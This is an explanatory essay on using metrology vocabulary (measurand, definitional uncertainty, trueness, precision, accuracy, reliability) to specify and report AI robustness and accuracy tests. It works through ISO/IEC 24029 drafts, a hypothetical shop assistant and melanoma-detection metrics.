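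VIM1 defined a measurand as a quantity "subjected to measurement", and VIM2 used almost the same words. VIM3 changed this to a quantity "intended to be measured". The official online entry, JCGM's *[VIM3] 2.3 measurand*, illustrates the difference with a steel rod. Say an engineer needs the length of a one-metre rod at 20 °C, but the room is at 23 °C. Steel expands by roughly 12 millionths of its length per degree, so the rod is about 36 micrometres longer than at 20 °C. Under VIM1's definition, the measurand is the length of the warm rod, which is what the engineer measured, while under VIM3's it is the length at 20 °C, so the engineer has to subtract about 36 micrometres from the reading.

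Sometimes the instrument disturbs the object. A voltmeter draws a little current from a battery, which lowers the voltage between the terminals. If a battery gives 1.500 V on its own and has an internal resistance of 100 ohms, a poor voltmeter with a resistance of 10,000 ohms will show 1.485 V. An engineer who knows both resistances can calculate the 1.500 V from that reading. In a 2014 annotation, JCGM says the benefit of the new definition is that people can often include such a correction in the measurement model.

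Mari explains the change by looking at how people report results, in the form "quantity = value". VIM1 seems to imply that the quantity on the left is the one the measuring system interacted with. This has the advantage of requiring no theory, but it makes the result depend on the instrument, so someone with a different instrument can do little with it. Mari would write "the quantity of the object… in the conditions…", which a reader can understand without knowing what equipment the laboratory owns. Measurement is then no longer purely experimental, because the engineer needs a model, such as one of how steel expands, to calculate the cold rod's length from the warm rod's.

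*The 2012 International Vocabulary of Metrology*, an article on the third edition, describes the change as introducing the "intention" of the analyst. Mari insists that the wording has nothing to do with psychology. An auditor can't use an intention that stays in the tester's head, so the definition only works if someone writes the intention down. In its notes, JCGM lists what the description needs, including the kind of quantity and the state of the thing that has it, and corrects chemists who give the name of a substance as the measurand. Glucose is a substance, so the measurand has to be a quantity such as the concentration of glucose in a patient's blood plasma at a stated time. "Robustness to typos" has the same defect as "glucose", because it names what the tester varies and leaves out the quantity to be measured.

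The GUM uses the same definition as VIM2, according to Ehrlich's slides on the International Measurement Confederation's website. An auditor who wants the newer meaning should therefore cite VIM3 by name.

### When the test becomes the definition

The physicist Percy Bridgman argued in 1927 that the concept of length involves nothing more than the operations people use to determine it. Mari finds a strong flavour of this view, known as operationalism, in VIM1's definition. People who report benchmark scores can easily slip into operationalism. For example, a company might test a model on 1,000 awkwardly worded questions, find that it answers 83% correctly, and publish "robustness: 83%".

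Suppose it then turns out that 200 of the questions were in the model's training data. The model got 95% of those right and 80% of the other 800, which gives the 83%. If the measurand is whatever the test met, 83% is simply the result and there is nothing to correct. If the company meant to measure how the model copes with awkward questions that are new to it, the better estimate is 80%. (This correction also needs a model, namely that the leaked questions were otherwise no easier than the rest.)

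The VIM allows operational definitions. VIM3 defines ordinal quantities through a conventional measurement procedure, so petrol's octane number depends on the agreed engine test. A benchmark can work the same way. "The share of these 1,000 questions that the model answers correctly at these settings" is a good measurand, and the leak does not affect it. But a claim about that quantity covers only those questions, and the problem arises when a company measures the narrow quantity and reports it under the name of the broad one.

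### The floor that a vague description sets

Any description of a measurand contains a finite amount of detail. JCGM defines *definitional uncertainty* as the component of measurement uncertainty that results from this limit. It is the practical minimum uncertainty for any measurement of that measurand. The GUM calls it "intrinsic uncertainty". The VIM4 draft keeps it as "definitional measurement uncertainty", according to the contents list in iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC DGuide 99*.

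If the engineer's drawing gives no temperature for the rod, and people might reasonably use the rod anywhere between 15 °C and 30 °C, "the length of the rod" covers a range of about 180 micrometres. To narrow that range, the engineer has to specify the temperature on the drawing, because a better instrument will not help.

The same thing happens with software. Imagine that an online furniture shop has an AI assistant that answers customers and changes their orders. The supplier promises to report "the drop in correct handling when customers word their requests differently". Three laboratories follow this description and get different results. One adds typing errors to the requests and finds a drop of 1 percentage point. Another has people rewrite the requests and finds a drop of 4 points. The third translates them into Finnish and back and finds a drop of 10 points.

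If every drop from 1 to 10 points fits the description equally well, the standard uncertainty from the wording alone is 9/√12, or 2.6 points. With 1,000 requests, the standard uncertainty from sampling might be 1 point, which brings the total to √(2.6² + 1²), or 2.8 points. With 100,000 requests, the sampling part falls to 0.1 points and the total to 2.6. Testing a hundred times as much reduces the total by only 0.2 points, while adding "rewritten by another person" to the description would rule out two of the three readings without any more testing.

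A definition can be too detailed. One that lists 500 exact pairs of original and reworded requests has hardly any definitional uncertainty, but the shop wants to know how the system will handle next month's customers, who will send different requests. It is sensible to stop adding detail once the remaining definitional uncertainty is small compared with the differences that matter to the buyer or the auditor.

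### "Under any circumstances"

The ISO/IEC 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks has two published parts and a draft. Part 1 is an overview that classifies methods as statistical, formal or empirical. It is a technical report, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted as *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24029-1* (2023). Part 2 covers formal methods, which use mathematical proof.

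Part 3, on statistical methods, is the part a tester of the shop's assistant would need, but ISO lists it as still under development. The draft from ISO (2025) is dated 8 December 2025. Voting on it closed on 28 April 2026, according to ISS's *ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3*, a page from Serbia's standards institute. The published wording may differ from what follows.

The draft calls an AI system robust if it can keep performing as well as it normally does "under any circumstances". Taken literally, this definition excludes every system. The shop's assistant, for example, will not maintain its performance if somebody cuts the power or a customer writes in cipher. Because every system fails, the definition does not help anyone choose between them. Testers could also never confirm robustness in this sense, because there would always be more circumstances to try, though a single failure would refute it.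 Nor does the definition specify how far performance can fall before the system stops being robust.

The drafters seem to know this, since in their next sentence they call the definition a "general goal" that involves several related properties. Such goals are useful. A transport ministry can reasonably want "safe roads", but its statisticians count something narrower, such as deaths per billion kilometres driven.

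Even the goal varies within the series. The introduction to Part 2 (ISO/IEC, 2023) uses "varying conditions" instead of "any circumstances", and the introduction to the Part 3 draft uses "locally varying conditions". A system that copes with small variations around familiar inputs could satisfy "locally varying conditions" but fall far short of "any circumstances".

### Domain and expected behaviour

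The useful part of the draft is its requirement that an organisation document, before testing, the *domain of use* and whether the claim is about conditions inside or outside it. If the method calls for it, the organisation must also specify how the system should behave when conditions change.

In Part 2, ISO/IEC define a domain as a set of possible inputs characterised by attributes of the environment. For a program that captures faces, the attributes might be that the face is at least 40 by 40 pixels and that more than 70% of it is visible. For the shop's assistant, they could be the language, the length of the message and the kinds of request the shop accepts.

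*In-domain robustness* is about unusual conditions within these limits. The draft's example is a speech recogniser for the German of Germany. Background chatter, a cheap microphone and technical terms borrowed from English all make recognition harder, but they are within the domain. *Out-of-distribution* (OOD) *robustness* is about conditions that typically lie outside the domain, such as Austrian speakers. A buyer in Salzburg can learn what to expect from a test on Austrian speakers, but running the test does not mean that the recogniser is suitable for them.

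The draft also counts a changed mix of familiar inputs as an OOD matter. In its example, the recogniser's domain has equal numbers of men and women, and then someone uses it where 80% of the speakers are men. Suppose it gets 96% of men's sentences right and 90% of women's. Its performance is 93% on the equal mix and 94.8% on the new one, even though it treats every individual speaker exactly as before. So a figure for robustness depends on the proportions of the inputs as well as on their range. (The draft is a little untidy here, because it discusses "distribution-shift robustness", which compares new data with the training data, under the heading for in-domain robustness. A tester would do better to describe both sets of data than to rely on either label.)

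The draft offers two ways to find the perturbations, the specified changes that the system should withstand. Working top-down, the shop's tester would start from the domain and list how customers differ, such as by dictating, typing on phones or writing in their second language. Working bottom-up, the tester would read records of failed requests and look for patterns nobody had thought of. The draft requires testing each perturbation separately where possible, and also testing meaningful combinations, since an assistant that handles dictation and poor grammar separately may not handle them together.

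The tester must then decide what a good response looks like, which is less obvious than it sounds. The draft describes several kinds of expected behaviour:

- *Stability* means that the output stays the same. If a customer adds a web link to the end of a message, the assistant should still cancel the same order.
- *Sensitivity* concerns how far the output, or the system's confidence in it, moves when the input changes. If someone adds a friendly sentence to a product review, a program that rates the mood of reviews should not become much less confident that the review is positive.
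- *Reachability* applies to systems that act over many steps. The tester checks whether a sequence of actions can bring the system into a particular set of states, for example one in which the assistant has refunded the same sofa twice.

The VIM uses "stability" and "sensitivity" for properties of measuring instruments, so a report should define both words. The draft also has a heading, *relevance*, for checking which parts of the input influenced the output. According to the draft, this check relies on subjective human interpretation of one input at a time, and its results are difficult to generalise.

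Stability does not imply correctness. An assistant that replies "please call our office" to everything is perfectly stable. Because stability tests don't check correctness, they are easy to run: the tester only compares two outputs and doesn't need to work out the right answer. Some changes to the input should also change the output. An assistant fails if it responds the same way when "cancel my order" becomes "don't cancel my order".

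### The same test, several numbers

The draft's most direct measure is the *performance drop*. The tester applies the same procedure under expected and unexpected conditions and subtracts one result from the other. Under the draft, the system counts as robust in that respect if the drop is below a threshold fixed in advance. On its own, this rule would pass a system that gets nothing right under expected conditions, because its performance can't drop any further.

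Another measure is the *share of failed tests*. The tester chooses a specific change, such as swapping neighbouring letters, applies it to many inputs, and counts how often the system breaks the expected behaviour. The result can be very different from the performance drop, so a supplier and a competitor could truthfully quote different figures for the same system. Suppose the shop's assistant handles 920 of 1,000 requests correctly as customers wrote them, and 880 after rewording. The drop is 4 percentage points, but 70 requests may have gone from right to wrong and 30 from wrong to right. In that case the outcome changed for 100 requests, so at least 10% fail a stability test.

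For rare failures, the draft uses *statistical reliability engineering*, in which the tester estimates the probability that a random perturbation breaks the expected behaviour. Simple sampling is impractical if this happens only once in a million tries. In *multi-level splitting*, the tester first looks for perturbations that push the network part of the way towards an error, then searches near those for ones that push it further, and so on. If about one in ten gets through each stage, six stages correspond to a probability of one in a million, and the tester needs thousands of tries instead of the many millions that simple sampling would take. The result depends on the probability assumed for each perturbation, so the measurand should include that distribution too.

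Under the same heading, the draft suggests that low entropy in a network's predictions indicates robustness. This seems weak as a general rule, since a network can be confident both before and after a perturbation and still be wrong.

*Separability metrics* estimate a lower bound on the smallest perturbation that would change a network's decision. *Curvature analysis* looks at the geometry of the network's outputs, on the theory that simpler shapes go with greater robustness. According to the draft, people should use both groups of methods to compare models and not "in isolation as an absolute assessment". The methods can support a claim that one model is more robust than another, but not that a model is robust enough. In ISO documents, "should" marks a recommendation and "shall" a requirement, so a supplier could ignore this restriction and still conform.

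The draft also mentions cross-validation, in which developers repeatedly retrain a network on different parts of the data and see how much its performance varies. It describes this as a rough estimate that can help compare algorithms. A further reason for caution is that each round produces a new network, so the variation is a property of the training method rather than of the particular network the shop is buying.

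Deliberate attacks show why the VIM3 definition of a measurand is useful. The draft measures *adversarial robustness* as the share of inputs that a network misclassifies when an attacker can change each one by up to a fixed amount. Most buyers mean the share for which *some* change within that limit would cause a misclassification, but a tester can observe only the share for which a particular attack finds such a change. A weak attack may succeed on 5% of inputs where a better one succeeds on 40%, so the observed share is a lower bound on the intended one. Someone who defines robustness by the attack's result will conclude that the network became less robust when the better attack came out.

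The draft's chapter on data comes close to VIM1's position. It says that in statistical assessment the tester captures the dimension of robustness "implicitly through the use of data" rather than defining it formally. If so, the dataset defines the quantity, as the benchmark did. The draft reduces this problem by requiring testers to document and justify how they chose or made the data. For the shop's problem, it also describes a good design that uses pairs of inputs, one normal and one abnormal, which differ only in the dimension under test.

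### What a proof requires

The formal methods in Part 2 require the tester to define robustness rather than leave the definition to the data. ISO/IEC describe three steps: the tester writes a mathematical model of the network, writes the requirement as a mathematical statement, and runs a program that returns a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. A typical requirement is that the network labels a picture "car" under any rotation within 5 degrees. A proof covers every rotation in that range, including those no one would have tried.

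This is a *local* property, because it applies to one picture and guarantees nothing about the next one in the test set. A *global* property holds for all possible inputs, but it is easy to write down only when each input variable has a clear meaning. Speeds and distances in an aircraft collision-avoidance system have such a meaning, but single pixels in a picture do not.

A tester can still combine proofs with counting. Suppose that, of 500 pictures, the program proves the property for 400, finds counterexamples for 40 and reaches no conclusion for 60. The property then holds for between 80% and 92% of these pictures. Testing more rotations could turn up new counterexamples and lower the upper figure, but only further proofs could raise the lower one.

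Part 2 also sets sensible conditions for comparing networks by their stability. The networks must perform the same task, and the tester must use the same domain and objective for each. These conditions would be just as useful for statistical results.

Formal methods are hard to apply to the shop's assistant at the second step because "asks for the same thing in different words", unlike "within 5 degrees", is not a mathematical statement. No one has a formula that separates the rewordings that keep a request's meaning from those that change it. The tester could prove something about a fixed list of synonyms, but that would leave out most of what customers do. The broader question probably requires sampling and human judgement, so the description has to be good enough for other people to repeat the work.

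### A measurand for the shop's assistant

Let D be the drop in the share of requests that the assistant handles correctly when someone rewords each request. A full description might read:

> D, in percentage points, is the share of requests the assistant handles correctly as customers wrote them, minus the share it handles correctly after rewording. The assistant is version 3.2, with the shop's standing instructions of 1 June 2026 and access to a copy of the order database. The requests are all those customers typed in English on the shop's website from 1 March to 31 May 2026. For each request, a trained writer who has not seen the assistant's reply writes one new version that asks for the same thing in different words and keeps all names, dates and order numbers. The assistant handles a request correctly if it makes the changes to the order that the shop's rules require, and no others, and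 if its reply contains no false statement about the order. Three members of staff judge this without knowing whether the request is an original, and the majority decides. Passing a request to a human does not count as handling it. The assistant has one attempt at each request, at the supplier's default settings for randomness and reasoning effort.

D is defined over the whole set of these requests, though the tester might reword only 1,000 of them. Another laboratory could draw a different 1,000 and still measure D, with some uncertainty from the sampling.

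The next table shows what can happen when the tester changes one item and keeps the rest. The figures are invented.

| Change to the description | Correct as written | Correct after rewording | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 88% | 4 points |
| System: version 3.3 | 96% | 90% | 6 points |
| Requests: from January, when half concern refunds | 89% | 82% | 7 points |
| Rewording: five new versions, and the assistant must handle all five | 92% | 80.5% | 11.5 points |
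| Judging: passing a request to a human counts as correct | 95% | 96% | −1 point |
| Settings: higher reasoning effort | 95% | 94% | 1 point |

Version 3.3 has a larger drop than version 3.2, although it does better on both kinds of request. A shop that compared only the drops would choose the worse assistant, so the supplier should report the two shares alongside the drop.

The January row comes from a change in the mix of requests. Suppose that in spring 80% of requests are simple and 20% concern refunds. Rewording lowers the score by 2 points on the simple requests and 12 on the refund requests, an average drop of 4 points. With equal numbers of each, the same assistant's average drop is 7 points.

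The large drop in the fourth row can occur even if none of the rewordings is unusually hard. Suppose the assistant always handles 80% of requests correctly however people word them, gets another 16% right half the time, and never gets the last 4% right. With one new version of each request, it succeeds on 80% plus half of 16%, or 88%. For a request in the middle group, the chance of succeeding on all five versions is only 1 in 32, so the success rate on all five is 80.5%. Both the average case and the worst of five are reasonable to measure, and a shop whose customers try again may prefer the success rate for a single version.

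The judging rule can even change whether a result counts for or against robustness. In the table, the assistant passes 3% of the original requests to a human and 8% of the reworded ones. If the shop has staff waiting, it may well regard this as what a robust system should do. The draft of Part 3 allows for this view, since it accepts that organisations can achieve robustness by handing control to an operator. If the shop has no staff at night, 8% of the reworded requests sent then go unanswered.

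The six drops are values of six different quantities, and none of them is an error. A supplier who reports "robustness to rewording" without describing the quantity measured could pick any of the six.

The description of D still has some definitional uncertainty, mostly in the phrase "the same thing in different words". One team of writers may change a few words while another rewrites the whole sentence. The shop can find out how much this matters by giving the same instructions to two teams and comparing the results. If the results differ too much, the instructions need more detail.

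The D that the tester intends may also differ from the D that the test actually applies. For example, a writer may accidentally turn "return two of the chairs" into "return the chairs". The assistant then correctly returns all of them, and the judges mark it wrong because the original customer wanted to keep some. If this happens in one rewording in a hundred, it could add as much as one point to a drop of 4. A second reader should compare each rewording with its original and remove the faulty ones, or the tester should estimate their effect and subtract it. Chemists have the same problem when they prepare samples. *The 2012 International Vocabulary of Metrology* suggests that laboratories often leave sample preparation out of their stated uncertainties, and that this may be one reason why so many results for the same measurand seem to disagree.

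The shop cannot yet take its definition of a correct answer from a finished standard. The Part 3 draft refers testers of language systems to ISO/IEC 23282 for performance metrics, which ISO's list of work on AI still shows as a committee draft.

Other systems will need different details, but a specification of robustness should have an entry for each of these fields:

- the quantity and its unit, including the formula and whether a drop is in percentage points or relative to the starting value (from 92% to 88% is 4 points, or 4.3%)
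- the system, with its version, standing instructions, tools and any other software around it, and the hardware if that changes the precision of its arithmetic
- the domain of use, and whether the claim concerns conditions inside or outside it
- the population of inputs, with the period or place they come from and the proportion of each kind
- the perturbation, with its strength, who or what produces it, and what it must leave unchanged
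- the number of perturbed versions of each input, and whether the result is an average or a worst case
- the expected behaviour, such as the same output, an output within stated limits, or a correct one
- the judging rule, including who applies it and how it treats refusals, partial answers and requests passed to a human
- the settings, such as randomness, reasoning effort, time limits and number of attempts
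- the known differences between what the test meets and what the claim is about, with the correction for each

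## Choosing what to compare against: accuracy

In the furniture shop's test, three members of staff decided which requests the assistant had handled correctly. If they misremember the refund rules, the measured drop will be wrong, however carefully the tester wrote the rest of the description. Every claim about accuracy depends on a reference like the staff's judgments, because accuracy is a comparison and somebody has to supply what the results are compared against. Metrologists have long disagreed about whether that reference should be the truth or the best available substitute.

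### Trueness and precision

Suppose an inspector weighs the certified 2.000 kg weight many times on each of two post-office scales. Scale A's readings average 2.008 kg, with a standard deviation of 1 g. Scale B's readings average exactly 2.000 kg, with a standard deviation of 10 g. Scale A has better *precision* because its repeated readings agree more closely with one another. Scale B has better *trueness* because the average of its readings is closer to the reference value. People usually express trueness as a *bias*, the average reading minus the reference value, which is 8 g for A and zero for B.

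*Accuracy* is how close a result is to the right value, so it depends on both constant error and random scatter. For a single weighing, the typical (root-mean-square) error is √(8² + 1²), or 8.1 g, on scale A and 10 g on scale B, so A is more accurate. If the clerk averages 100 weighings, the random scatter shrinks by a factor of ten and the typical error becomes 8 g on A and 1 g on B, so B is more accurate. If the clerk also subtracts the known 8 g from A's readings, A is again more accurate.

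These meanings are fairly recent. According to ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2023), the first part of the ISO 5725 series, "accuracy" once covered only what is now called trueness, but many people took it to mean the total distance of a result from a reference value, including random scatter. Statisticians already called the systematic part "bias". Members of some professions, such as doctors and lawyers, had philosophical objections to that word, so "trueness" was introduced as a positive-sounding replacement.

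ISO 5725 and VIM3 both define accuracy as closeness to a true value, but ISO 5725 adds that in practice people substitute an *accepted reference value*. ISO 5725 is mainly about measurement methods, whereas VIM3's entry is about a single measured value. In an ISO 5725 experiment, several laboratories apply one method to identical items, and the organisers use the results to estimate the method's bias and scatter at each level of the quantity. They estimate each level separately because a method that works well for high concentrations of lead in water may work poorly for low ones. The series covers only methods that give results on a continuous scale, so it does not formally apply to a program that answers "malignant" or "benign".

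### The dispute over the true value

A true value is consistent with the definition of the quantity. Because every definition leaves out some detail, there is usually a set of true values. JCGM's *2.11 true quantity value*, the VIM3 entry, describes this set as unknowable in principle and in practice. Some metrologists do without the concept of a true value and check only whether results are compatible with one another. The GUM deals mainly with cases where the definition is detailed enough to give essentially one true value, and it treats the word "true" as redundant.

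VIM3 nevertheless defines accuracy by a true value, while it defines error by a reference value. Mari (2023) calls this a "hybrid approach" in *An overview of the VIM4 2CD*. VIM3 defines trueness by a reference value too, but compares that value with the average of an infinite number of readings, which nobody can take.

The mixture can produce odd results. Suppose the certified 2.000 kg weight has picked up 3 g of grime since its last calibration, and a scale shows 2.003 kg. Under VIM3's definitions, that reading is perfectly accurate and has an error of 3 g. Yet JCGM's VIM3 entry *2.13 measurement accuracy* includes a note that a measurement is more accurate when its error is smaller.

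For VIM4, the editors rewrote all three definitions in terms of reference values and made true values a special case of these. JCGM explained the reasoning in 2021. People who believe that accuracy is about the true value can still accept the new definitions as correct, if broader than necessary, and so can people who think true values are meaningless, because the definitions don't require them. The editors also dropped the requirement for an infinite number of readings and asked only for enough to make the random scatter of the average negligible.

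Many people who believe in true values objected to defining accuracy as closeness to a reference value. JCGM's *Template for comments and convener's observations* (2023) records their objections and the replies. The European Commission pointed out that a reference value may be very inaccurate, especially if it comes from a poor reference procedure. IUPAC called the definition fundamentally incorrect. It argued that if the reference value is known, the closeness is also known, to within the measurement uncertainty, so there is nothing left to estimate. IUPAC also denied that a true value can be a reference value, since nobody can use a value they don't know.

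A commenter writing through ISO used atomic clocks to argue against replacing "true value" with a term that also covers human conventions. The definition of the second depends on the frequency of an undisturbed atom, which is a fact of nature. People who build the best clocks spend much of their effort estimating how far their clocks may be from that frequency, so the broader term weakens the idea they most need.

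The working group kept the new wording to keep the entries consistent. The introduction to the 2026 ISO/IEC draft still defends it as leaving room for different views of the true value. JCGM decided in January 2026 to leave comments on substance for a later edition, so the objectors are unlikely to change the wording in this one.

The new wording is probably more useful for AI testing, because testers nearly always compare a system's answers with somebody else's. But it shifts the difficulty to choosing the reference. A developer can satisfy the definition by comparing a program with a very bad set of answers, as the Commission feared, so an accuracy figure means little unless the developer also says where the reference answers came from.

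### Whether accuracy is a number

VIM3 notes that accuracy "is not a quantity" and is not given a numerical value. In a 2016 annotation, JCGM adds that people call single values, sets of values and instruments accurate, and that none of these uses has an established way to calculate a number. On a strict reading, a metrologist may say that one scale is more accurate than another but not that a scale is "95% accurate".

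In 2021, the VIM4 editors instead regarded accuracy as a quantity that is generally known for a procedure or an instrument and generally unknown for a single result. BelGIM and VNIIM, the Belarusian and Russian metrology institutes, objected that accuracy is a qualitative idea. VNIIM argued that nobody can rigorously combine a bias and a standard deviation into a single index. The two scales illustrate the problem, since their ranking changed with the number of weighings. The working group replied that accuracy can be interpreted in both ways.

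The second draft, JCGM (2023), drops the note that accuracy is not a quantity. It allows people to report a procedure's accuracy through its bias and standard deviation, and an instrument's accuracy through its maximum permissible error. For a single result, where the reference is an unknown true value, people sometimes report the measurement uncertainty.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. BelGIM also allowed people to express accuracy through bias, standard deviations and uncertainties, provided they did not treat accuracy itself as the quantity. Under either approach, the reported number is the value of a quantity more specific than accuracy, and the report should name that quantity.

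### What the labels are

In machine learning, "accuracy" is by definition a number, the share of a system's outputs that agree with the *labels*. Labels are the answers that somebody has attached to the test cases. If the outputs are categories, this share estimates what the VIM editors briefly called "examination accuracy", the chance that an output matches a reference value.

Machine-learning accuracy does not separate trueness from precision. One program might fail on the same 8 scans out of 100 every time, while another has an 8% chance of failing on each scan every time it runs. Both score 92%. Running each program three times and taking the majority answer would raise the second score to about 98% and leave the first at 92%.

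The labels are reference values, and their quality varies enormously. ISO lists four ways to obtain an accepted reference value, with the last only for cases where the others are unavailable. Each has a rough counterpart in AI testing:

| Source of the reference value | Comparable label in an AI test |
|---|---|
| Theory or established science | The answer to a sum, or a proof that a computer has checked |
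| A value assigned by a national or international organisation after experimental work | A certified sample, for a program that identifies substances |
| Consensus from joint experimental work under a scientific or engineering group | A diagnosis on which a panel of specialists agrees |
| The mean of a specified population of measurements | The average rating from a large group of users |

Engineers often call all of these "ground truth". The phrase is harmless for arithmetic answers but misleading when the label is an opinion. If two radiologists see a tumour and a third does not, the dataset may record "tumour", just as it would if all three agreed. The certificate for a 2 kg weight gives an uncertainty, and labels need one too, such as the share of reviewers who disagreed. In Bilson and colleagues' test on Scottish land cover, the labels came from an earlier automatic map, so the classifier's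 score measured its agreement with another program rather than with the actual land cover.

The term "ground truth" is also misleading when the label correctly records the wrong thing. Police records may list every arrest accurately, but a program that predicts arrests perfectly could still be poor at predicting crimes, because police do not catch everyone and sometimes arrest the wrong person. Better record-keeping would not solve this, because arrests and crimes are different measurands.

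### How far wrong labels can move the score

Suppose a program decides whether scans show a tumour and agrees with the labels 92% of the time. From experience with similar labels, the tester believes that 5% are wrong but doesn't know which. On a yes-or-no question, the program and the label can agree because both are right or because both are wrong. If both are wrong on x scans in every 100, the rest of the table follows:

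| | Label right | Label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Program right | 92 − x | 5 − x |
| Program wrong | 3 + x | x |

The program is therefore truly correct on 97 − 2x scans in every 100. Since x can be anything from 0 to 5, its true accuracy is between 87% and 97%.

To get a single figure, the tester has to make an assumption about how the errors overlap. Testers usually assume the errors are independent, so that the program is no more likely to fail on a wrongly labelled scan than on any other. If t is the share of scans the program truly gets right, its agreement with the labels is 0.95t + 0.05(1 − t). Setting this equal to 0.92 gives t = (0.92 − 0.05)/0.90, or about 96.7%, close to the top of the range.

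That result favors the developer, and the assumption behind it is often doubtful. A blurred scan is hard for both the radiologist and the program to read. If the developer trained the program on labels from the same radiologists, it will also have learned some of their mistakes. If the program repeats three of the five label errors, it is actually correct on 91% of scans, slightly below its reported score.

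A perfect program would score only 95% on this test. If another program scores 98%, it must repeat at least three of the five label errors, and its true share of correct answers is between 93% and 97%. The formula for independent errors would give an impossible 103%, so the errors can't be independent. The program with 98% could well be worse than the one with 92%.

Testing more scans with labels of the same quality would not narrow these ranges. Specialists could instead recheck the cases where the program and the label disagree, along with a random sample of those where they agree. If the first program was right in four of its eight disagreements per 100 scans, then 5 − x is 4, and it is truly correct on 95% of scans. The sample of agreements tests the 5% estimate. A developer who rechecks only the disagreements will never find a mistake that the program shares with the labels, so the corrections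 can only raise the program's score.

A 5% error rate is realistic for well-known benchmarks. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) used an algorithm to pick out suspect labels in ten popular test sets, then had people check them. It estimates that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average, and at least 6% in the validation set of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema and colleagues, 2024) estimates that about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, contained an error. That figure includes unclear questions and questions with more than one right answer, as well as wrong labels.

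Label errors matter more as systems improve. Suppose a system is wrong on 2% of questions and the labels are wrong on 6%, independently. The label is then wrong in about three-quarters of the disagreements, so a tester who counts every disagreement against the system will usually be wrong about them.

Suppose an AI model attempts 50 research calculations in theoretical physics, and its final answers differ from the human solutions on five. If specialists recheck those five and find that the model was right and the human solution wrong on two, the model's score rises from 90% to 94%, because each problem counts for two percentage points in such a small test. Agreement is stronger evidence of a correct answer here than on yes-or-no questions, since independent mistakes in a long calculation rarely lead to the same wrong formula.

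### Choosing which errors to count

Even with perfect labels, the tester must still decide how much each kind of error matters. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) discusses an app whose makers claimed it could detect melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, with "99.8% accuracy". Melanoma is so rare that a program that always answers "benign" could be about as accurate.

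Imagine three programs that each examine 10,000 moles, of which 20 are melanomas. The first always answers "benign". The second is cautious: it finds 18 of the melanomas and raises 300 false alarms. The third is selective, finding 12 with 20 false alarms. The table compares them on five common metrics:

| Metric | What it measures | Always "benign" | Cautious | Selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all answers that are correct | **99.8%** | 97.0% | 99.7% |
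| Recall | Share of melanomas that the program finds | 0% | **90%** | 60% |
| Precision | Share of alarms that are melanomas | undefined | 5.7% | **37.5%** |
| F1-score | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 0% | 10.7% | **46.2%** |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of the shares correct among melanomas and among benign moles | 50% | **93.5%** | 79.9% |

(Precision in this sense has nothing to do with the scatter of a scale's readings. Doctors call recall "sensitivity".)

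Each program ranks first on at least one metric. The five metrics are different measurands, so the tester cannot find the right one by measuring more carefully. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues call the choice "techno-normative" because it combines a technical formula with a judgement about which errors are acceptable. Overall accuracy, for instance, gives a missed melanoma the same weight as a false alarm.

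One could make the judgement explicit by deciding how many false alarms are as bad as one missed melanoma. The cautious program misses six fewer melanomas than the selective one but raises 280 more false alarms, so it is better if a missed melanoma is worse than about 47 false alarms. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that such a figure assumes people can weigh a patient's death against the efficiency of a health service, which some find ethically unacceptable. But a hospital that picks either program has in effect made that comparison already, and stating the figure makes it easier to criticise.

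F-scores tend to hide it. They have a setting, β, that gives more weight to recall as it rises, and the F1-score sets β to 1. A tester who cares more about missed melanomas might choose β = 2, but the cautious program would still score lower than the selective one, at 23% against 54%. It scores higher only when β is above about 5.2. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that the effect of β is not proportional, so even someone who knows how much more recall matters will have trouble choosing the right setting. Reporting precision and recall separately avoids this problem, although people must then decide what level of each is good enough.

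ISO/IEC TS 4213 (2022), a technical specification for assessing machine-learning classifiers, covers metrics of this kind. The AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that neither the Act nor existing technical standards prescribe a metric for a particular use. The European Commission has told the standards bodies that accuracy in the Act means a system's capability to perform the task it was designed for, and that they should not confuse this with statistical accuracy. A developer who quotes the share of correct answers has therefore not yet shown that the system is accurate in the Act's sense.

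The description should also include the population, as with robustness. Suppose a specialist clinic uses the cautious program on patients whose moles are melanomas in 10% of cases. If the program still finds 90% of melanomas and raises false alarms on 3% of benign moles, its precision rises from 5.7% to about 77% without any change to the program.

Photographs add a further choice, because a dataset often contains several from one patient. If a developer puts some of them in the training data and others in the test data, the program may do well on the test partly because it was trained on photographs of the same patient's skin. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest that dividing the data by patient can give a better idea of how the program will perform on new patients. However, dividing it this way makes it harder to balance the two sets for properties that vary between images, such as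 the type of camera.

The choice of metric also determines how much wrong labels distort the result. Suppose someone has wrongly labelled 10 of the 9,980 benign moles as melanomas and all the other labels are right. Only 0.1% of the labels are wrong, so the cautious program's measured overall accuracy can't change by more than 0.1 percentage points. But the test set now appears to contain 30 melanomas. If the program treats the 10 mislabelled moles like any other benign ones, it will probably call all of them benign, and its measured recall will fall from 90% to 60%. A tester who plans to report recall should therefore check the 30 moles labelled as melanomas first.

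## Fixing the conditions of repetition: reliability

A hospital that buys the cautious melanoma program knows the program finds 18 of 20 melanomas. If someone runs it again on the same photographs, it may find the same 18 or a different 18. A buyer who cares about this will probably ask whether the program is "reliable". But that word has several established meanings, and a supplier could truthfully answer yes under one and no under another.

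### Uptime, test scores and intended behaviour

Engineers use "reliability" to mean working without failure. *Reliability* (2014), an entry in the IEC's online dictionary, Electropedia, defines it as the ability to do what is required, under given conditions, for a given length of time. A note adds that people also use the word for the probability of doing so. If a machine fails at random once every 1,000 hours on average, its probability of running for 24 hours without failing is e^(−24/1000), or 97.6%.

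Software does not wear out. According to ISO/IEC's *Product quality model* (2023), faults in requirements, design and implementation, or changes in its surroundings, limit its reliability. Whether it fails in a given hour therefore depends on what people ask it to do, so for the furniture shop's assistant it makes more sense to count requests than hours. If the assistant has a 99.9% chance of completing each request without failing and receives 1,000 requests a day, its chance of a failure-free day is 0.999^1000, or 37%.

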